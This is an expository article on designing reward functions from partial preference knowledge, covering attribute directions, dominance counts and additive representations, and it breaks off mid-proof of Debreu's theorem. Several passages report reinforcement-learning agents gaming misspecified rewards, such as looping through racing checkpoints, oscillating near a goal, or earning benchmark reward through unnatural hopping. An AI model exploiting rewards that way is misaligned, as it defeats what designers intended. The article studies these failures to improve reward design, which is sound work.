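# Specifying reward orderings from partial preference information and attribute directions

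## Outcomes, attributes and the designer's partial knowledge

A reward function assigns numbers to an artificial agent's behaviour so that a learning algorithm can search for behaviour that scores higher. Its designer has to express numerically which outcomes are better, but most outcomes are better in some respects and worse in others. A drive can be quick but risky, or safe but slow and expensive. The designer usually knows which direction is better for each attribute, such as fewer collisions, but often cannot say how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid one collision.

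Decision theorists have studied this kind of partial knowledge since the 1960s. They ask which outcomes a person's stated preferences already rank, what must be true of those preferences for the ranking to hold, and which further questions would settle the rest. The same problems arise for reward functions, but there an agent's actions have uncertain outcomes, and the agent learns from whatever ranking it is given, including any mistakes in it.

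### Four trips

Suppose a designer is writing a reward for a delivery vehicle and has four possible trips to compare. The designer scores each trip from 0 to 10 on safety, speed and cheapness, with higher scores better on all three.

| Trip | Safety | Speed | Cheapness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 9 |

Each trip is an *outcome*, a complete result that can be better or worse than another. Its *attributes* are the measured features that describe it, here safety, speed and cheapness. The *direction* (or sign) of an attribute is whether more of it is better or worse when the other attributes stay fixed. Many raw measurements, such as collisions, seconds and dollars, are worse when higher, so the designer recodes them as *directed attributes*, for which more is always better.

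The designer has to choose the attributes, and the reward will not account for any that are left out. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing everything one wants from a task and asking why each item matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because of time, which trip duration in seconds can measure; "avoid tolls" matters because of cost. A real vehicle would need more than three attributes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and a range of effects on people outside the car.

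Even with only three attributes, no trip is best on all of them. Trip A is the safest, C the fastest and D the cheapest. *Tradeoffs Under Certainty* (Keeney and Raiffa, 2014), a chapter of a textbook first published in 1976, describes this as common when objectives conflict. The designer knows which direction is better for each attribute, but not the exchange rates between attributes.

### Orders, and numbers that stand for them

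The basic relation in the theory of preference is "at least as good as". If A is at least as good as B but not vice versa, then A is strictly better. If each is at least as good as the other, the designer is indifferent. An order is *complete* when the relation holds in at least one direction for every pair of outcomes. A *partial order* leaves some pairs unranked. The designer has not yet made a judgement about an unranked pair, so it differs from a tie, which is a judgement that two outcomes are equally good.

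Some gaps in a designer's preferences may never be filled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a preference order. Some come from lack of knowledge or reflection, and the person would reach a single answer with enough thought. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing to determine which. In the hardest cases, the person cannot compare the alternatives at all, as in a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A designer who has never thought about how much speed a point of safety is worth probably has the first kind of gap, in which case more questions will help. If the gap is of the third kind, forcing the designer to give a number creates a preference that did not exist before.

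A good choice does not always require complete knowledge of preferences. Someone who must take one of five objects and knows which is best does not need to rank the other four. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) note in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* that software that asks users about their preferences can likewise make good, even optimal, decisions without complete information. This is the main reason to take partial knowledge seriously instead of treating it as an unfinished specification.

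Both kinds of order also need *transitivity*, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This can fail when options have several attributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball, and sees no other differences between them. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because the first box would have to score higher than itself.

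Where the order is complete and transitive, a *value function* can usually represent it. A value function gives better outcomes higher numbers and equally good outcomes equal ones. Only the order of the numbers has meaning. Say that three outcomes have values 2, 5 and 6. Squaring gives 4, 25 and 36, and the ranking is the same, although the lower gap used to be three times the upper one and is now less than twice as large. Any other increasing transformation would do as well. (A *utility function*, which ranks gambles by their expected value, allows much less stretching.)

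"Usually" allows for one well-known exception, the lexicographic order, which gives one attribute absolute priority, so that the second matters only to break ties on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* records that the economist Gerard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent such an order when attributes vary continuously. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one can. Multiplying safety by 121 and speed by 11, then adding cheapness, works because one point of safety outweighs the combined maximum of 120 from the other two.

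That last sum is an *additive value function*, the form that nearly everything in this field starts from. For the delivery vehicle it reads

V = w₁ × safety + w₂ × speed + w₃ × cheapness,

where each *weight* w is the multiplier on one attribute's score. (More generally, each term can first bend its score, so that the step from 2 to 3 counts for more than the step from 8 to 9.) With weights of 3, 2 and 1, trip A gets 27 + 16 + 6 = 49. The weights are exchange rates. Here one point of safety makes up for three points of cheapness.

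A weight is an exchange rate, so it has meaning only for a given scale. If the designer scored safety from 0 to 100, trip A's 9 would become 90, and the weight would have to drop from 3 to 0.3 to express the same preference.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. The designer of the delivery vehicle therefore needs only two more numbers, rather than three. Without the additive form, the designer would have to rank 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible trips, even with whole-number scores. However, Eisenführ, Weber and Langer (2010), in *Decision making under certainty and with multiple objectives*, call the additive function the simplest and most important of its kind but say that a decision maker may use it only under certain independence conditions.

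A designer who doesn't know the exact weights may still have partial information about them. The signs are the easiest to get, because once all attributes are directed, no weight can be negative. Shi and Knox's method starts from this constraint. The designer may also be willing to rank the attributes, for instance by saying that going from worst to best on safety matters more than going from worst to best on speed. Or the designer may answer a few questions about which of two trips is better, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights.

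### Rewards, returns and policies

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent finds itself in some *state*, such as a position on a map, and picks an *action*, such as a move north. The environment then passes to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is just a number. The whole sequence of states and actions in one run is a *trajectory*. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount on later ones:

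G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. The agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance, is its *policy*. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, meaning the average over everything that chance might bring.

Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* illustrates this with an agent that moves around a grid and should reach a goal cell quickly. If the agent receives −1 on every step until it arrives, a five-step trajectory has a return of −5 and a nine-step one −9 (without discounting), so quicker routes rank higher, as intended. A reward of +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move can rank slower routes higher, though it seems to express the same aim. The agent can keep stepping away from the goal and back, collecting 1 on every second move, and reaching the goal would end the reward.

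The order that matters is therefore the one given by each trajectory's return, the sum of its rewards. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) state that, among trajectories with the same starting state, one ranks at least as high as another exactly when its return is at least as large. For the vehicle, a trajectory is every position and steering movement of a trip, and the outcome is the trip's scores on the three attributes. If the rewards along each trip add up to the weighted sum of its scores, the return is an additive value function over trips.

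Any two finite returns are either equal or one is larger, so a reward function ranks every pair of trajectories, including pairs on which its designer has no opinion. A designer who knows only which direction of each attribute is better, but writes a reward function, also sets every exchange rate between attributes, perhaps without noticing.

### Rewards that rank outcomes wrongly

The same lecture shows how easily the filled-in rates can be bad. A car receives +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. If it drives four steps and crashes on the fifth, its return is +3, while a car that never leaves its parking space gets 0. Both signs are correct, but the drive that ends in a crash still has the higher return because the penalty is smaller than the four points of progress before it.

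Published research contains the same error. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten closely, in most cases by corresponding with the researchers. For nine of the ten reward functions, they could compare a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return, even though staying parked is obviously better. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards hardly apply, but excluding it still leaves six of eight with the wrong ordering.

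A reward that Min and colleagues published in 2019, which Knox reproduces, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds (v − 40)/40 at each step for speed, where v runs from 40 to 80 km/h. At 80 km/h the speed term is worth 1, so ten steps at full speed offset the collision penalty. Designers may miss this trade-off because the penalty looks large compared with the reward for any single step.

Designers mostly choose these numbers by trial and error. The eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had all written a linear reward, trained an agent, and then adjusted the weights or attributes until the behaviour looked right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

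They also watched 30 people design a reward. The task was set in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have expressed the task exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added something else, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy departed from the task for at least some placements of food and water.

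One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The participant had ranked states by how good each is to be in at a given moment, but the algorithm ranks behavior by its total reward over time. Booth and colleagues found this way of thinking in 83% of participants, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Experienced engineers might do better, since the participants were mostly graduate students, with seven advanced undergraduates, and had an hour each. But real tasks involve more than four numbers. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) attribute many known failures to the same mistake, in which designers misjudge what small rewards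 add up to. One example is a racing agent that circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes.

Judging a finished reward is not much easier than writing one. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners two finished rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty world, along with an expert's ranking of trajectories. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 could see the returns their weights gave to pairs of example landings, and six also saw a score for how well their reward's ranking agreed with an expert's. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in an average of 63% of runs for the six who saw the score and 20% for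 the other five. The groups were small and the standard errors are about 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, 20% is low for people who do this professionally, and those five had adjusted their weights about 50 times each.

Language models now write many of these rewards, and theirs typically outperform hand-written ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that most of the rewards they write are still weighted sums, which set exchange rates between attributes, and that later rounds of revision mainly tune the coefficients. The benchmarks used to grade these rewards can also rank behaviors wrongly. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid should walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both study authors, but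 the researchers also scripted a humanoid that hops along facing backwards and another that rocks in place, and these earned about as much.

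## What the signs alone settle

A designer who says that more safety is better, other things equal, makes two claims. One is that more safety is better whatever the speed and cost of the trip, and the other is that this is true at every level of safety. When both claims hold for every attribute, the designer can rank some outcomes without choosing any weights. Under simple assumptions, the designer can rank about a quarter of all pairs of outcomes with three attributes, but only about one pair in five hundred with ten.

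### What a direction claims

The words "other things equal" limit the claim to options that are alike in other respects. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who said to his wife while choosing furniture, "A round table is better than a square one." Hansson was comparing tables of similar height, wood, finish and price, so he didn't mean that any round table is better than any square one.

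The formal version of this condition is *preferential independence*. Take any two levels of safety, s and s′, and any two settings, r and r′, of all the other attributes. Safety is preferentially independent of the rest if

(s, r) is at least as good as (s′, r) exactly when (s, r′) is at least as good as (s′, r′).

The designer can then rank the safety levels once, with speed and cheapness fixed anywhere, and reuse that ranking for every other trip. (A weighted sum needs more than this, namely the same independence for every group of attributes, which the next section covers.)

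Preferential independence alone does not give an attribute a direction. Suppose the delivery vehicle carries cut flowers that keep best at 5°C. On every trip, fast or slow, 5°C is better than both 15°C and −5°C. Temperature is preferentially independent of the other attributes, but neither "warmer is better" nor "colder is better" holds along the whole range. The usual fix is to recode temperature as its distance from 5°C, for which less is always better.

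That recoding makes four degrees too warm as bad as four degrees too cold. If frost does more harm than warmth, the designer can instead use two attributes, degrees above 5 and degrees below 5. The signs then leave a slightly warm load and a slightly cold one unranked, which is right if the designer has not yet decided between them.

Designers also tend to think of ordinary outcomes when they state a direction, but a training algorithm can find extreme outcomes where the direction reverses. A later section covers this problem.

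### Directions that change with context

Some preferences fail the independence condition. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so no single direction for wine is right in both cases. Agrawal (2015), in *Qualitative Decision Methods for Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, notes that a wall material and a paint may each be the preferred choice for a building, but may release toxic gas when used together.

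The simplest fix is often to use a better attribute. The builder can add air quality, for which more is always better, and the diner can replace the colour of the wine with how well it suits the soup. If no such attribute comes to mind, the designer can state the direction conditionally. A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) records such statements. For each attribute, the user names the other attributes that affect the preference over its values, called its parents, and ranks those values separately for each combination of the parents' values. Each ranking assumes that all other attributes are held fixed. If no attribute has parents, the CP-net is just a list of unconditional directions.

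In the dinner example, soup has no parent and the diner prefers fish soup, while soup is the parent of wine. Three comparisons, each changing one item, give a chain:

fish soup and white wine > fish soup and red wine > vegetable soup and red wine > vegetable soup and white wine.

The first and last steps come from the wine preferences, and the middle step comes from the preference for fish soup with the wine fixed. The chain ranks all four dinners. If the directions were unconditional, with fish soup and white wine always preferred, fish with white would be best and vegetable with red worst, but the other two dinners would not be ranked against each other.

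The extra ranking has a side effect that Boutilier and colleagues call somewhat surprising. Fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right wine, so getting the soup right has priority over getting the wine right, though the diner never said so. A designer who makes one attribute's direction depend on a second attribute also gives the second attribute priority, perhaps without meaning to.

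Conditional statements can also contradict each other. Suppose the diner is indifferent between the soups but still wants the wine to match. Fish with white is then better than fish with red, which is as good as vegetable with red. Vegetable with red is in turn better than vegetable with white, which is as good as fish with white. Fish with white would have to be better than itself, so no ranking can satisfy the statements. Boutilier and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the user is never indifferent between two values and the network has no cycles, meaning that no attribute depends on itself through a chain of parents.

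Conditional directions also make comparisons harder to compute. With unconditional directions, a computer can check whether one outcome dominates another by comparing them on each attribute in turn. In a CP-net, it has to search for a possibly long chain of single-attribute improvements leading from one outcome to the other. For attributes with two values each, this is still quick if the network is a tree. But *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard for some networks without cycles, even if no attribute has more than three parents, which means no known algorithm is fast on every instance. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the network may contain cycles, which researchers believe is harder still. The proof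 works by translating planning problems into preference comparisons.

Finding the best outcome is much easier than comparing two arbitrary outcomes. In a network without cycles, a computer can do it in one pass, setting the attributes without parents to their best values, then setting their children, and so on down. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that used this pass to rearrange an on-screen medical record whenever the reader opened or hid a part of it. A reward function, however, has to compare arbitrary outcomes, including mediocre ones. The rest of this section assumes that the designer has found attributes with unconditional directions.

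### The dominance theorem

Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, represent an incomplete preference order by the set of all value functions consistent with it. These functions agree on every pair the person has ranked, but they can disagree on the rest. A designer's directions are consistent with every increasing value function, meaning one that goes up whenever one directed attribute goes up and the others stay fixed. If all of these functions rank outcome x at least as high as outcome y, the directions settle the pair, and x's ranking over y is a *necessary preference*. If two of them disagree, the directions leave the pair open.

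One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every directed attribute and better on at least one. The central result is that the signs settle the pairs in which one outcome dominates the other, and no other pairs. (Two outcomes with identical scores are simply tied.) In symbols, with n directed attributes,

V(x) ≥ V(y) for every increasing V exactly when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every attribute i.

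Dominance is enough because we can turn y's attribute levels into x's by raising them one at a time. No step can lower V, so V(x) is at least V(y). For the delivery vehicle, trip B scores 7 on safety, 5 on speed and 6 on cheapness. Raising safety gives (9, 5, 6), and then raising speed gives (9, 8, 6), which is trip A. The designer's directions must hold at (9, 5, 6) even if no real trip has those scores.

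For the converse, suppose that x is worse than y on some attribute k. It is then possible to build an increasing function that ranks y higher. Give attribute k the weight M and every other attribute the weight 1, and add up the weighted scores. The difference between the two outcomes is

V(y) − V(x) = M(yₖ − xₖ) − (the sum of xᵢ − yᵢ over all the other attributes).

The last sum is fixed and yₖ − xₖ is positive, so the difference is positive once M is large enough, which proves the result.

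Trip A scores one point higher than trip D on safety and four points higher on speed, but three points lower on cheapness. If safety and speed each have a weight of 1, a weight of 2 on cheapness is enough to put D ahead, with 8 + 4 + 18 = 30 against 9 + 8 + 12 = 29 for A. Under the weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the previous section, A wins by 49 to 41. Both sets of weights are consistent with everything the designer has said.

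Reversing the ranking of other pairs takes more extreme weights. A trip with scores of (10, 10, 5) is far safer and faster than one with (0, 0, 6), and only slightly more expensive. To prefer the second trip, a designer would have to value one point of cheapness more than ten points of safety and ten points of speed combined. Hardly anyone would, but the directions alone do not rule it out. Even a loose limit on the weights would therefore rank more pairs.

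The function in the second half of the proof is an ordinary weighted sum, so knowing that the value function has this form doesn't let a designer rank any additional pairs if they know only the signs of the weights. Additivity helps only when combined with some information about trade-offs. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, expresses such information through the slopes of the utility function. Saying that colour is five times as important as price means that utility rises five times as fast with better colour as with a better price. From directions alone, a designer knows that each slope is positive but not how any two slopes compare.

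The four trips form six pairs, and the signs settle only one of them. A is better than B on safety and speed and equal on cheapness, so A dominates B. In each of the other five pairs, each trip is better than the other on at least one attribute.

Even that one ranking depends on how finely the designer scores cheapness. A and B both score 6, but if B costs one cent less, a finer scale would put B ahead on cheapness, and the signs would settle nothing. Rounding away small differences is often sensible, but it assumes that a cent doesn't matter, which is already a little information about trade-offs.

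A dominated trip can still rank above one that no trip dominates. B can never be the best of the four trips, because A always beats it. No trip dominates C, but with weights of 3, 2 and 1, B scores 37 and C scores 36.

### How few pairs dominance ranks

A simple model shows how quickly dominance becomes rare. Draw two outcomes at random, with n attributes that vary independently and continuously, so that ties never occur. On each attribute, each outcome has a one-half chance of being the better one. The chance that the first outcome is better on all n attributes is (1/2)ⁿ, and the same goes for the second. The chance that either dominates the other is therefore

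2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ,

a formula that Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) also derive in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* It gives 1/4 for three attributes and 1/512 for ten. The survey of driving rewards in the previous section listed eight considerations, which would leave 127 of every 128 pairs unranked if they were independent.

Coarse scores allow somewhat more pairs to be ranked, because a tie on one attribute doesn't prevent dominance. If each of three attributes takes a whole-number score from 0 to 10, all equally likely, the chance that one outcome scores at least as high as another is 6/11 on each attribute. Leaving out identical outcomes, about 32% of pairs can then be ranked on all three attributes, compared with 25% when ties can't occur.

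Someone who only wants the best outcome may care less about pairs than about how many candidates remain after discarding the dominated ones. Imagine 1,000 random outcomes on just two attributes, safety and speed, lined up from safest to least safe. An outcome can be dominated only by one ahead of it in the line. The outcome in place u therefore survives if it is the fastest of the first u, which has probability 1/u. The expected number of survivors is

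H₁₀₀₀ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.49.

Now add cheapness as a third attribute. The outcome in place u survives if, among the first u outcomes, none beats it on both speed and cheapness. By the two-attribute result, an average of Hᵤ of those u outcomes are undominated on speed and cheapness, so any particular one survives with probability Hᵤ/u. Adding this up over all 1,000 places gives

H₁/1 + H₂/2 + … + H₁₀₀₀/1000 = ½ × [(H₁₀₀₀)² + (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/1000²)] ≈ ½ × (56.03 + 1.64) ≈ 28.8.

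About 29 of the 1,000 outcomes are therefore undominated. The same step works for any number of attributes, and *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives it as a general recurrence. The following table applies the recurrence to 1,000 independent outcomes.

| Attributes | Share of pairs ranked | Undominated outcomes out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
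| 2 | 1/2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 29 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 157 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 537 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 765 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | 999 |

With three attributes, the signs eliminate 97% of the candidates for best outcome but leave three-quarters of the pairs unordered. With ten attributes, they no longer eliminate candidates well. Jacobovic and Zuk show that the change in large collections happens when the number of attributes is around the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is about 7 for a thousand outcomes and 14 for a million. Nearly every outcome is dominated well below that number, and hardly any is well above it. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) locates the point at which dominance almost disappears from the whole collection. For 1,000 outcomes, this takes about 20 attributes, and only one outcome is then expected to be dominated.

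Simulated optimization problems behave similarly. Allmendinger and colleagues generated problems with 1,024 possible solutions and between 2 and 20 objectives. Fewer than 5% of solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. When they compared random pairs, the share in which neither solution dominated the other was close to the formula's prediction. They traced the small gap to chance correlations between objectives.

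### When attributes move together or against each other

The attributes of real trips are rarely independent. Dominance is more common when desirable attributes tend to occur together, as when quiet roads are both safer and faster, and less common when they conflict, as when toll roads are faster but more expensive.

For three attributes with normally distributed scores, the size of the effect has an exact formula. Suppose that every two attributes have the same correlation ρ. Subtract one random outcome from another, and the three differences are also normally distributed, with the same correlation. One outcome dominates when all three differences have the same sign. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the probability that three such variables are all positive, and doubling it gives

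share of pairs ranked = 1/4 + (3/2π) × arcsin ρ.

The chance that one of two outcomes dominates the other is 25% at ρ = 0 and 50% at ρ = 0.5. The second figure matches a numerical calculation in *Calculations involving the multivariate normal and multivariate t distributions* (2017). The chance falls to 13% at ρ = −0.25 and to zero at ρ = −0.5. Three attributes cannot all be more negatively correlated than that, because at −0.5 their standardized scores always add up to the same total. Any gain on one attribute then comes with an equal total loss on the others, so no outcome can dominate another.

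Positive correlation matters even more when there are many attributes. Differences on n attributes with a correlation of one-half between any two can be modeled by drawing n + 1 independent numbers from the same normal distribution and subtracting the last from each of the others. The differences are all positive exactly when the last number is the smallest, which has probability 1/(n + 1). They are all negative with the same probability, so dominance ranks 2/(n + 1) of all pairs. For ten attributes this is 18%, compared with 0.2% under independence. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) covers other positive correlations ρ, for which the share falls roughly as n raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ. When there are many attributes, this is much slower than halving with each new attribute.

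Attributes that compete for the same resource have the opposite effect. In *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions*, Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013) model this case, which they consider more typical of real data. Their example is hotels, where good quality and an attractive location usually mean a high price. Their model in effect gives each outcome one point to divide among its attributes. If outcomes may leave any amount of the point unused, about 242 of 1,000 remain undominated on three attributes, compared with 29 under independence. If every outcome uses the whole point, all 1,000 remain undominated.

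Simulations that vary the correlation directly show effects of similar size. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts the solutions that no neighbouring solution dominates, in problems with two objectives and 262,144 possible solutions. The average count was 82,093 at a correlation of −0.9 and 672 at +0.9. In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012), a list of 100 solutions could always hold every undominated solution to a two-objective problem, but with five objectives it could do so only at correlations above 0.5.

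Reward designers probably face the unfavourable case more often. Engineers rarely compare a good option with one that is worse in every way, because someone has usually discarded the worse one already. Once the dominated options are gone, each remaining option is better than the others in some ways and worse in others. If B is removed from the four trips, for example, the signs rank none of the three remaining pairs.

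### Whether people choose the dominant option

The theorem describes what a designer's stated directions imply, but it could be a poor predictor of what people choose. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested this with choices between two phone plans. Each plan had two to four charges, such as a monthly fee, a price per unit of data and the cost of the device. Participants chose for a customer whose data use they knew, and could earn more by picking the cheaper plan, so every question had a right answer. Each participant made 50 choices, including ten repeated questions.

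Shubatt and Yang measured how close each pair of options came to dominance. They divided the overall difference in value between the two options by the sum of their differences on each attribute, weighted by importance and all counted as positive. The ratio is 1 when one option dominates, because nothing cancels, and close to 0 when the advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the delivery vehicle, the ratio is 12/12 = 1 for A against B, 8/14 = 0.57 for A against D, and 1/17 = 0.06 for B against C.

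Participants gave different answers to the same question about 5% of the time when the ratio was near 1, and more than four times as often when it was lowest. They also made more mistakes, took longer to respond and doubted their choices more as the ratio fell. The pattern remained when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost between the two plans, so the trade-offs themselves seem to make the choice difficult, not only how close the plans are in cost.

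If people slip at random, and independently each time, an inconsistency of 5% corresponds to a mistake in about 2.6% of choices. Someone who made the same mistake both times would not show up in this figure. People almost always respect dominance, at least when it is this easy to see. So if a designer still prefers B to A after a second look, the reason is probably that B is better in some way the three attributes leave out, or that one of the directions is wrong, rather than a slip.

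Dominance can be harder to see when outcomes are uncertain. One lottery dominates another if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts. In the lottery data that Shubatt and Yang analysed, inconsistency was still 16% for the pairs closest to dominance, and rose to nearly 30% for those furthest from it. These data came from other experiments, so the comparison with phone plans is rough. But each lottery question appeared twice in a row, which should have made it easier to answer consistently.

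A dominated option can also influence choices between the others. In the *decoy effect*, which Huber and colleagues documented in 1982, adding an option that is clearly worse than one alternative, but not clearly worse than its rival, leads more people to choose the first alternative. Shubatt and Yang explain this as a reaction to difficult comparisons. When people can't easily tell which of two options is better, they favour the one they can see beats a third. Trip A dominates B, but C and D do not. A designer who looks at all four trips may therefore favour A more than one who sees only A, C and D, even though B gives no information about how much speed or cheapness is worth. Anyone who asks designers to compare outcomes to learn their weights should leave out dominated outcomes.

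## When the ordering can be written as a sum

Dominance ranks few pairs once there are many attributes, so designers usually add up the attributes' scores. Even if every attribute's direction is correct, a sum may not match the designer's preferences. For example, a sum requires the saving that makes up for a slower trip to be the same whether the trip is safe or dangerous.

### Correct signs are not enough

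Suppose the designer of the delivery vehicle values trips by

V = safety × speed + cheapness,

with every score above zero. All three directions hold everywhere, because V rises whenever one score rises and the others stay fixed. But a point of speed is worth as many points of cheapness as the trip has points of safety. Take one trip with speed 6 and cheapness 5, and a slower one with speed 4 and cheapness 8. If both score 1 on safety, their values are 11 and 12, so the slower trip is better. If both score 9 on safety, their values are 59 and 44, and the faster trip is better. This is a reasonable preference for someone who cares about speed mainly when the vehicle drives safely.

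No sum with one term per attribute can reproduce this ranking. The two trips always have the same safety score, so in a sum they would have the same safety term, which would cancel out of the comparison.

*Mutual preferential independence* excludes such reversals. It requires that, for every group of attributes, the ranking of outcomes that differ only within the group does not depend on the levels of the other attributes. With three attributes, the designer's directions already cover the groups of one, so only the pairs add a requirement. In the example, safety and speed are the only pair that meets the condition. Speed and cheapness fail it. Safety and cheapness also fail it, because the exchange rate between them depends on speed.

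An ordering defined by a product can sometimes still be written as a sum. If V were safety × speed × cheapness, its logarithm would be log safety + log speed + log cheapness, which ranks all trips the same way. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, do the reverse, turning a sum into a product by taking exponentials. Independence is a property of the ranking, so a designer can't judge it from the formula alone.

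### Debreu's theorem

Every ranking that comes from a sum satisfies mutual preferential independence. Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a paper that first appeared in 1960, proved that the converse also holds under some further conditions. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a slightly more general version, which requires the following:

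- The order is complete and transitive, and it covers every combination of attribute levels, including combinations that never occur.
- The levels of each attribute form a connected range, such as all speeds from 0 to 10 and not just the whole numbers.
- The order is continuous. If one outcome is strictly better than another, small enough changes to either leave it better.
- At least three attributes matter, meaning that for each of them a change in that attribute alone sometimes makes an outcome better or worse.
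- The attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

There are then continuous functions v₁ to vₙ, one for each attribute, such that

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

ranks all outcomes correctly. (Debreu's original version had one more technical condition, which any range of real numbers satisfies.)

The lexicographic order from the first section shows why continuity is one of the conditions. If safety has absolute priority, the attributes are still mutually independent, but the order is not continuous, because even a slightly less safe trip ranks below every safer one, however slow and expensive the safer trip is. No sum can represent this order when the attributes vary continuously.

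The functions are unique, except that the designer can multiply all of them by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each. So once the designer gives the worst level of each attribute a value of zero and the best possible trip a total of one, every other value is fixed. Value functions in general allow many more changes. For example, squaring V would still rank the trips correctly, but the result would no longer be a sum.

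The theorem gives a curve for each attribute. The weighted sum from the first section also assumes that each curve is a straight line, so every one-point increase on a given attribute's scale adds the same amount to the sum.

Wakker prefers a version of the theorem that replaces continuity with two conditions on trades. *Restricted solvability* requires that if a trip would be better than some target with one level of an attribute and worse with another, some level in between makes the trip and the target equally good. The *Archimedean* condition requires that enough equal steps along an attribute pass any given level. Neither condition implies that every loss can be made up for by a gain elsewhere. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a firm that would not enter the cocaine market for any profit. A designer can likewise hold that no available saving makes up for a collision.

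### Why equal steps produce a sum

The proof measures value the way we measure length, by counting equal steps. Bouyssou and Pirlot show how to find equal steps using the example of a consultant choosing an office. To accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20, the consultant needs the share of clients nearby to rise from 70% to 78%. If the share starts at 78%, it must rise to 88% to make up for the same five minutes. The two increases are therefore worth the same to the consultant, although one is eight percentage points and the other ten.

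For the delivery vehicle, let s₀ and c₀ be a starting speed and cheapness, and let s₁ be a better speed. Let c₁ be the cheapness for which (s₀, c₁) is exactly as good as (s₁, c₀). The steps from s₀ to s₁ and from c₀ to c₁ each count as one unit. Next, let c₂ and s₂ be the values for which (s₀, c₂) and (s₂, c₀) are both exactly as good as (s₁, c₁). This gives each attribute a second one-unit step. If value is a sum, any two trips with the same total number of steps must tie, so (s₂, c₁) and (s₁, c₂), which both have three steps, should be equally good.

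Nothing so far guarantees that tie, but a third attribute does. Let f₀ be the safety level of all the trips so far, and find a level f₁ that is one unit better. Now write each trip as (speed, cheapness, safety), with ~ for "exactly as good as". Trading a unit of cheapness for a unit of safety gives

(s₂, c₀, f₀) ~ (s₁, c₁, f₀) ~ (s₁, c₀, f₁).

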